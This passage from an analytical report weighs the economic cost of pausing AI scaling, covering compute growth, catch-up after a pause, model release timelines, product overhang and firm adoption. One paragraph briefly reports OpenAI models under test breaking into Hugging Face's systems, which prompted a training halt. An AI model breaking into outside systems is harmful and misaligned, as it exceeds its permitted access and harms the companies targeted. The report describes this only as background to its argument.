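The cost of a deliberate slowdown also depends on how fast compute would have grown without it. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that growth will slow anyway. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and look at the returns before paying for more. Each step takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction.

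Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A laboratory can rent less than $30 million of compute almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the laboratory needs a very large data centre and probably a power plant, which take two to three years. At $300 billion, existing chip factories can no longer meet the demand, and a new one takes four to five years. When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

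Companies can avoid some of these delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better forecasts of economic returns would let investors commit earlier. Edelman and Ho think the effect could be half as large as their estimate but doubt that it will disappear. They also note that a laboratory can keep scaling up its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips.

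A deliberate limit takes less away if scaling would have slowed anyway. Under the proportional model, a rule that allows research compute to double each year removes half of the horizon's growth if compute would otherwise have quadrupled each year, but only 12% if it would have grown 2.2-fold. The forecast seven-year delay would result from OpenAI's expected budget, so it would also be part of the baseline for measuring the cost of a later pause.

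The leading laboratories have not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Both rates are higher than the 2.2-fold annual growth that Edelman and Ho started from. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The leading laboratories can grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

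It is hard to tell whether growth in the compute used for the largest training runs has begun to slow, because about half of notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 and that GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 940 septillion calculations.

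### What improves without larger runs

In the equations, A covers everything other than training compute that lengthens the time horizon, including better training methods, post-training, and the software that lets a model use tools. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grew fourfold a year, A would account for a third of the horizon's growth at the lower end of that interval and nearly three quarters at the upper end. The claim that half of the growth would continue under a freeze of the largest runs is therefore a central estimate, and the true share could be well below or above half.

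The price of existing capability would also keep falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a version of OpenAI's o3 model that could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Estimates of the rate vary with the benchmark and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work with yearly declines ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold.

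During a pause, however, the average decline would probably be slower than 13-fold. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors match it. If no new levels of performance appeared, every capability on sale would get older and its price would fall more slowly. Even at 4.7-fold a year, a task that costs $10 today would cost about $2 a year from now.

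The cost of finished work falls proportionally less than the price of benchmark answers. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out that a firm also pays for repeated attempts, software that checks the output, and a person to approve it. Another commenter suspects that prices have fallen partly because investors are covering the laboratories' losses. If so, a pause that frightened investors could slow the fall in prices even if the technology for cheaper inference kept improving.

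Roodman and Bye do not break the decline down by cause, which matters because some of the causes depend on larger models. GPT-5.6 Luna was a new model, so at least part of its price advantage came from new training. Developers often improve a small model by training it on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. If frontier models stopped improving, small models could keep catching up for some time. Open models follow the frontier so closely that the best that can run on a personal computer might catch up after about a year of a pause. They would then have no stronger model to learn from.

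Post-training would also continue, on a fixed base model. Researchers could teach the model new skills and make it more reliable, but they need compute to test methods and run the model on practice tasks, so a cap on all research compute would slow them down. Engineers could improve harnesses and integrations under either kind of restriction, since this work mostly requires their time and access to a running model.

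More and better chips for inference would help too. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed depends partly on a chip's calculations per second, but also on its memory and its connections to other chips, which have improved faster. With 4.6 times the capacity, laboratories could serve more customers with the same model or let each agent work longer on a difficult task. Whitfill and colleagues count only research compute, so their model has no separate term for inference capacity.

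The table separates these gains by what they depend on.

| Source of improvement | Largest training runs stop growing | All research compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| More and better inference chips | Continues | Continues |
| Harnesses, tools and integrations | Continues | Mostly continues |
| Cheaper inference with the same model | Continues | Continues, with fewer experiments to guide it |
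| Post-training | Continues on a fixed base model | Slows |
| Smaller models | Continue to approach the frozen frontier | Approach it more slowly |
| Algorithms that pay off only at larger scale | Researchers cannot confirm that they work | Researchers cannot confirm that they work |

The last row is the reason to expect somewhat less than half of the horizon's growth to continue during a long freeze. The equation assumes that an improvement in A is equally valuable at any scale and that experiments can find it without a larger run. But some methods may help large models a lot while barely helping small ones. A pause of a few months would hardly affect researchers, because they would still have many ideas to test at existing sizes. Over several years, the lack of larger runs could become the main constraint.

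### Catching up with more chips

A laboratory that pauses for a year can make up some of the delay if data centres keep expanding in the meantime, because it resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped. Gan (2026) calculates how much in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months. The speed of research rises with the square root of research compute, and also as the laboratory's own AI improves.

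Because of the square root, research capacity doubles every 12 months. If it starts at 1, the capacity accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed, the laboratory completes the takeoff period in 18 months, by which time it has accumulated 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. A laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months resumes with capacity 2. By month t it has accumulated 2^(t/12) − 2, so it reaches 1.83 units after 23.2 months. It therefore finishes 5.2 months late and recovers 56% of the time lost to the pause.

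The delay shrinks gradually, from 12 months for the first new milestone after the pause to seven months for one that would have come in month 12. A pause in the tenth month leaves the laboratory less time to recover, so it finishes about 8.5 months late.

How much AI contributes to research doesn't affect these delays, because the paused and unpaused laboratories go through the same sequence of models, using each to build the next. It does affect how much capability is missing in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up research tenfold over the takeoff period, and the second half of the progress takes only three months. When the unpaused laboratory finishes in month 18, the paused one has made just 23% of the progress. Users could therefore face a very large gap in capability less than half a year before the paused laboratory closes it.

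The final delay is shorter than the 12-month pause only because compute keeps growing during the pause. If compute grew at half its usual rate during the pause and at its usual rate afterward, the final delay would be 8.4 months. If it did not grow at all during the pause, the delay would be the full 12 months. Gan's figure of fourfold growth a year is somewhat high for the world as a whole. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With the 2.6-fold annual growth in Li's more recent comparison and the same 18-month takeoff period, the final delay would be 6.6 months.

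The laboratory can also use its additional chips to serve customers or do safety research. After a year's pause in Gan's scenario, it would need only an eighth of its compute to follow the original path exactly 12 months late, instead of the half it would have needed before. Gan studies policies in which the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the original path. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the cheapest policy that meets Gan's limit on risk starts with 7.5 months of safety research. Under this policy, customers lose 52% of the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five, because that value grows enormously towards the end of the five years, when the laboratory is back at full capability. Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not estimate them from data.

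Whitfill and colleagues' equations also imply catch-up, although their paper does not discuss it. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a laboratory can return to the training compute it would otherwise have had as soon as the pause ends. A will be too low because of the missed experiments, but easier improvements will remain to be found, so A will grow faster than usual until it returns to its old path. The loss in this model is therefore temporary if hardware growth is uninterrupted, but if a slowdown makes laboratories buy fewer chips, the loss lasts as long as they have fewer chips. Even a temporary loss harms users, and the harm comes later if they are slow to adopt new models.

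A laboratory may be unable to jump straight back to the old trend after a pause. Edelman and Ho point out that developers use each increase in scale to learn how well an algorithm works with more compute, and want to know this before they pay for a much larger run. If training compute had been growing fourfold a year, then after a one-year pause the next run would have to be four times as large as otherwise planned to catch up in one step. Developers might do an intermediate-sized run first, which would add months to the recovery.

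### Precedents for a compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and can be used once the pause ends. People usually raise it as a safety objection to pausing, because capability might then jump and leave researchers and the public little time to adjust. The same jump would also reduce the economic cost of the pause.

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 135 entries in a database of costs and production and from 21 case studies. It found no good example of an outside event, such as a war or a ban, stopping a technology while an important input kept improving, followed by a quick return of progress to its old trend.

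The land speed record came closest to an overhang. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines had meanwhile improved a great deal, and private buyers could now get jet engines. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite reach the pre-war trend before stalling again. Optical cables also show a pause followed by rapid recovery, but the pause came from a technical difficulty rather than an outside event, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. The discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the forum LessWrong included another partial case, the United States navy between the world wars, but a navy's size mostly reflects international tensions and how much a country is willing to spend.

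This search gives some reason to doubt a full recovery, but less than one might expect from "several hundred graphs". Most of those technologies were never interrupted from outside while their main input kept improving, so they could not have shown an overhang. The one clear case that was interrupted this way progressed faster afterwards. A reader of AI Impacts adds that the usual bottleneck elsewhere is research into the technology itself, whereas in AI it may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

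AI Impacts also offers several explanations for the lack of precedents, and they fit a ban better than a short scaling pause. Temporary restrictions tend to become permanent or lead to stricter rules. In 1974, American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, and the guidelines that replaced the suspension a year later were stricter than the rules before it. If the same happened with AI, laboratories could have plenty of chips but no permission to use them. A ban can also drive away investors and talented people, who may not come back when it ends. A laboratory that kept selling its models and running experiments during a scaling pause would have a better chance of keeping them.

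The other explanation is that a restriction on AI could reduce the investment that makes chips better and more plentiful, because AI is one of the largest markets for them. Racing cars had no such influence on investment in jet engines. The supply would hold up at first, because a large data centre takes two to three years to build and most of the capacity due during a one-year pause would already be under construction when the pause began. If laboratories responded by ordering less, the shortage would appear a few years later, in the middle of the recovery.

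## How long it takes to turn a trained model into a product

Customers would not notice a scaling pause on its first day, because laboratories would still be preparing models they had already trained for release, and software teams would still be building products on models already on sale. When the pause starts to cost users anything depends on how long this preparation takes, and the size of that cost depends partly on what software teams can build with existing models.

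### From the end of pretraining to release

After pretraining, a laboratory puts a model through post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. Testing starts before post-training ends, on intermediate versions called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of an early version before staff could use it widely. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra similarly had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before internal use. The laboratory then adds safeguards against misuse and often lets a few customers try the model before general release.

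Laboratories seldom publish the date pretraining ended, so the table starts from the earliest dated sign that a model existed, usually the start of outside testing. The testing dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled them with Claude and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Earliest dated sign | General release | Interval |
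|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024: outside testing starts | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025: METR receives a checkpoint | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025: a British government institute starts testing | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026: Apollo Research receives a checkpoint | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
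| Claude Mythos line | 24 February 2026: staff start using Mythos Preview | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | March 2026: press reports that pretraining has ended | 23 April 2026 | About a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | About July 2026: estimated end of pretraining | September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

The fall from seven months to under two weeks exaggerates the change. OpenAI had only recently trained GPT-4 when it began looking for testers, whereas the checkpoints that testers received in 2025 and 2026 may have been almost finished. One figure for 2024 starts from training itself. Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The model had gone on sale seven months before he spoke, so the gap between training and release was two to five months, or longer if he meant the revised version of October 2024.

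The one-month estimate for GPT-5.5 is probably too short. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, which became GPT-5.5, and expected a "very strong model" in a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The biosecurity group SecureBio was already testing checkpoints on 2 April, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) mentions that some Nvidia staff had tried the model for several weeks before its release. OpenAI could hardly have made the model usable within days of finishing pretraining, so pretraining had probably ended some time before Altman's message.

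The estimate for Astra comes from an outside tracking page, *GPT 6*, and part of the interval was a deliberate delay. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that this run restarted on 28 August and acknowledges that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

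This halt affected customers quickly because it interrupted post-training on a model that was close to release. If OpenAI had instead delayed a larger pretraining run, Astra could have arrived on time, and a later model would have been late.

Laboratories have little room to shorten the pipeline further without dropping tests. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. The European Union's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk, but several recent models were given far less time.

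### Finished models as stock

A laboratory that has trained a model but not released it has something new to sell during a pause. Anthropic's Mythos line is the clearest recent case. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from general sale because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Only partners who would use it to defend important software got access. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a laboratory initially kept from all public use. Anthropic notes that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict access.

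On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. A manager at the company attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days after the release, Anthropic suspended access under a US export-control directive, and it later restored access (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*). It released an upgrade, Fable 5.1, on 1 September (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

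If Anthropic had stopped training larger models on 24 February, when its staff started using Mythos Preview, its ordinary customers could still have received a large improvement in June. Fable 5 was a newer model, but Anthropic describes its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so most of the gain already existed in February. The first upgrade those customers might have missed was Fable 5.1, which came more than six months after the pause would have begun. They would have received that too if Anthropic could have made it through post-training alone.

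The time needed to release a trained model delays the loss from a pause but does not shorten it. If a laboratory finishes a frontier model every six months and needs two months to release each one, a pause that begins just after it finishes a model first affects customers eight months later, when the next model would have come out. If the pause lasts a year, customers get that model a year late, because it still needs two months of preparation after training. The laboratory may benefit more than its customers from having finished models still to release, because it can launch something new while training is paused. If it spread out its releases for this purpose, it would protect its income while customers waited for a model that already existed.

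Most customers would gain little if Anthropic lifted its remaining restrictions on Fable 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and in early use more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model that handles restricted requests. The restrictions matter much more in biology and computer security. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while Fable 5 at launch passed most biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic could extend such benefits by improving its safeguards and vetting more researchers, without training a larger model.

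OpenAI also had unreleased capability in July 2025, when an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the announcement, an OpenAI researcher said that the company did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months (Willison, 2025). Jerry Tworek, another researcher there, pointed to the polish that public releases require, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*. A colleague quoted by Willison said that people at frontier laboratories usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, though this result had surprised many of them too. An outsider who dated the start of a pause from the last public release would therefore underestimate the stock of unreleased capability.

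A finished model still needs chips to serve it. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first, because it could not predict demand and was unsure of its capacity. OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for its next model, Spud.

### The gap that laboratories describe

Once a model is on sale, somebody still has to design a product that uses it well. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, calls a model's unused ability a "product overhang". In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalls feeling in 2024 that models could do things for which nobody had built a product, and says he still feels that way. pragmaticai's *AI Doesn't Have a Model Problem* quotes Madhu Guru, a product leader for Google's Gemini, as writing in August 2025 that AI has "a product problem.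 Not a model problem", because most products force it into familiar designs.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the broader term "capability overhang", which also covers value that customers fail to get from existing products. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, wrote that models can do far more than most people experience. In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, says that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big.

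All of these people have an interest in the claim, because it encourages customers to buy more of the existing products and attributes disappointing results to something other than the model. OpenAI published its report on the overhang together with an expanded range of services for governments. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* describes the warning as advertising and objects that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere.

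The report contains some direct evidence of unused features. Among active users of ChatGPT's paid business version, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. But more than four in five had tried each tool, and the figures don't measure how much the rest would gain from using it.

Two months after publishing the report, OpenAI gave up Sora partly to make room for a new model, which suggests that it still considered the next model important despite the unused capability of existing ones. The company was trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, so the decision reflects the value of a better model to OpenAI, which may differ from its value to users. New models can also be useful even while the gap persists. If Cherny saw an overhang in 2024 and sees one now, products must have put much of the progress in between to use.

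### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a model can read files, run commands, look at the results and correct its own work. Software was a natural place to start because a computer can often check whether code runs. Cherny says in a podcast transcript on Versolexis that Anthropic developed the necessary abilities in sequence, with a model learning first to write code, then to use tools, and then to operate a computer.

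In mid-2024, coding products mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. Cherny says Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on sale since June, was not yet good enough for much more. He joined Anthropic in September and built a small program that let the model run commands on his computer. When he asked what music was playing, the model wrote a short script to query his music player, which had not occurred to him. The model could therefore already write code and use it as a tool, though products still mostly offered completion.

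The first version of Claude Code took Cherny a couple of days. After some months of refinement, Anthropic released it internally, and 20% of the company's engineers used it on the first day. The public release came in February 2025, eight months after that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For much of that time, nobody at the company had tried the idea, which is good evidence that at least one valuable product lagged behind the model it needed.

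Use then grew quickly. By January 2026, customers included Uber, Netflix, Spotify and Salesforce, Cherny told Fortune (2026). According to xskill's *Head of Claude Code*, which draws on another interview with Cherny early that year, Claude Code accounted for 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and its number of daily users had doubled in a month. Cherny said in the same interview (transcript at Versolexis) that growth was still accelerating a year after the launch. Cherny has an obvious interest in the product's success, but the commits are public.

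This growth did not come from the 2024 model. In the spring of 2026, Cherny told Platformer that he had not written a line of code for over six months and that the wider shift to AI-written code had started about six months earlier. That was around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, nine months after Claude Code went on sale. The harness had also improved by then, so the timing doesn't show how much of the shift was due to the model. Still, Claude Code began as a better way to use an existing model, and it seems to have taken over most of some programmers' work only with later models. Cherny says the models still make mistakes in large and complicated codebases.

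Better models also made some earlier product work unnecessary. Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), drawing on a talk by Cherny, reports that Anthropic deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions sent with every request, because Claude Opus 5 no longer needed it. The deleted instructions had presumably helped weaker models, so product work can make up for some of a model's faults.

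Product work cannot always make up for an ability that a model lacks. Earlier Claude models struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even when engineers gave them extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone, with a minimal harness. A better model can also gain more from the same tool. In another game, access to a file of its own notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of Claude Opus 4.8. Games are a narrow test, however, and Anthropic chose which ones to report.

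### Personal agents

Personal agents do errands for their users, such as sending email, booking travel and buying things. They need to be more reliable than coding agents before people will trust them, because a coding agent can run a test and try again, while an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the money. Cherny tries Anthropic's agent Cowork on his own travel whenever a new model comes out. He says the results were usually tolerable, but then it booked eight flights and five hotels in one attempt with only one mistake, a hotel that cost around $5,000 a night. He now uses it for every trip.

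Astra was measurably better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the underlying skill of operating ordinary software. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI released a faster harness on the same day and attributes a 1.9-fold gain in speed to the harness and the model together. Engineers could have achieved some of that gain with the older model by improving the harness.

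Consumers can adopt AI products quickly because they don't face the legal and budget reviews that slow down large companies. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had grown from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users. People may hesitate longer before letting an agent spend their money than before trying a chatbot. But if personal agents spread at anything like ChatGPT's pace, a pause that delayed the reliability they need would affect consumers sooner than it would affect most firms.

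### What teams could build on a frozen model

When OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, work on customer-facing products continued (Fortune, 2026). The halt was far too short to show when product teams would run out of useful work, but the history of Claude Code suggests that they could stay busy for much longer. If Anthropic had frozen its models for a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cherny could still have built his prototype and released it within that year.

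A freeze would also give teams a more stable model to build on. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts a new frontier model from the major laboratories every 8 days in 2026, compared with every 38 days in 2023. Cherny says people who build on models have to readjust every month. During a pause, they could spend that time connecting a model to more systems, speeding up its harness or narrowing safeguards that block harmless requests. Some of their effort would go into workarounds that the next model made unnecessary, as happened with most of Claude Code's instructions. That wasted effort is also a cost of the pause, although the products would look better in the meantime.

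Products that mainly offer a new way to use a proven ability could therefore proceed, and a year of such work seems plausible in fields where few people have tried to build them yet. Products that depend on long, unsupervised work would more often have to wait. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to convert a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. A team with an older model could split such a job into smaller pieces and check each one, but the checking would take some of the time the customer hoped to save.

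## How fast firms absorb AI, and what holds them back

A firm can buy an AI product in an afternoon but take years to get more output from it. Researchers track a firm's progress by measuring whether it uses AI at all, how much of its work goes through AI, and whether its output changes. "Adoption" can refer to any of these, which is one reason published adoption rates range from a quarter of firms to more than two thirds.

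### From any use to an effect on output

The lowest recent figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses of all sizes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) used them to estimate that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. In December 2026, Fortune reported that the Census figure had reached a quarter of all businesses, and more than 60% in computing and publishing. The bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, including accounting and marketing, so part of the rise over that period reflects the new question.

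*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher figure in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia: 69% of firms actively used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. The research teams asked identical questions in all four countries, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the results can be compared across those countries, but not with the Census figure.

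Payment records give a result in between. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which provides company cards and payment software and whose customers may be keener on new software than the average business. A shop owner who sometimes asks a free chatbot to draft a letter might answer no to the Census Bureau and yes to a survey of executives, and would not appear in payment records.

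Much workplace use of AI is light. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers say AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

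The effect on output is smaller still. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw some effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The two results are compatible because a company can profit from AI in one department without a noticeable change in its overall productivity.

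| Source of data | Who is covered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | American businesses | Use in any business function | About 25% |
| Payment records, September 2026 | Probably Ramp's customers | Paying for an AI product or service | More than 50% |
| Four-country survey, 2025–26 | Senior executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | American employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
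| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | American employees | Daily use at work | 16% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Four-country survey, 2025–26 | Senior executives | Any effect on jobs or productivity in three years | About 10% |

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for the same effects across the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs appeared small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on people early in their careers. The effect on productivity also appeared small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the economists attribute this mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

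*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an economist's post in the newsletter aleximas, disagrees, citing a large upward revision to the aggregate data in March 2026 as a sign of AI gains. Although the rise began before generative AI spread, AI could still have added to it later, and national totals cannot separate AI's contribution from other causes. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, so it offers little evidence about the models released since. They do expect large and lasting productivity effects eventually, partly because AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, prompted other inventions and kept improving. A scaling pause would slow AI's improvement.

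*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured gains from AI at American firms lag behind the gains executives perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Some of the gap may close with time, because when a firm uses AI to design a better product, the benefit reaches its sales figures only after customers buy it. Executives may also overrate a tool they chose to buy.

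### Why reorganisation takes so long

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Paul David told its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Electrification had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when electric motors' share of factory power had just passed half.

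In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners had little reason to tear down old buildings that were still serviceable, so the change had to wait for new factories. David notes that the growth of electric motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

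Electricity itself improved over those forty years. Power companies built larger and more efficient stations, the price of power fell, and motors got better. If engineers had stopped improving electricity in 1899, some factories might never have found it worthwhile to convert. People often cite this history as evidence that firms need decades to absorb a new technology, whatever its quality, but the delay reflects both slow owners and an immature technology. We therefore can't infer from it how long firms would take to absorb a technology that had stopped improving. AI also reaches firms over the internet, so a manager who wants to reorganise an office around it does not have to wait for the building to wear out.

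*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, analyses the investment firms make in reorganisation, which official statistics mostly miss. A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million of output a year. Ten employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, so output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has gained new procedures, better-organised data and trained staff, but statisticians do not count these as output. When the ten employees return to their usual jobs, the new procedures add $300,000 a year, and measured productivity rises to 3% above where it began. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

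Official figures therefore understate productivity while firms are making such investments, and can overstate its growth later, when firms benefit from the uncounted assets. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated this effect for earlier computer hardware and software. Their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017, which included the uncounted investment, was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

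The J-curve may explain why AI could be useful and yet have had little measured effect so far, but measured productivity would dip in the same way if the redesign achieved nothing. The hidden investment would also have to be large to conceal a large gain, and executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week are probably not reorganising whole companies around it, though they may have delegated the job. The theory matters for a pause because firms that had already invested would keep earning the return. Measured productivity could then rise quickly even though no new frontier models appeared, and this would hide the cost of the pause at first, as a simple lag would. Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues in *The AI Moment?* that because transformations take time, policymakers have to look for early signs in the data and in businesses.

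Skills are slow to build partly because workers have to learn where a model fails. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that quality can stagnate or worsen when a task is beyond the model's abilities, or when AI encourages people to multitask or rely on it too heavily. Each new model changes what AI can do well, so a pause would spare workers and product teams some relearning.

Regulation delays even firms that are willing and able to adopt AI. A hospital may have to show that a diagnostic tool is safe before doctors can rely on it, then repeat some of that work when the supplier changes the underlying model. If no new models came out for a year, the hospital's safety evidence could stay up to date for that year. But if regulators reject a tool because it makes too many mistakes, the hospital needs a better one, which a pause could delay.

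### A software company that doubled its output

Software developers adopted AI early, and their tools record what they do, so researchers can follow the effects more closely than in most industries. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. The company put no limit on engineers' use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

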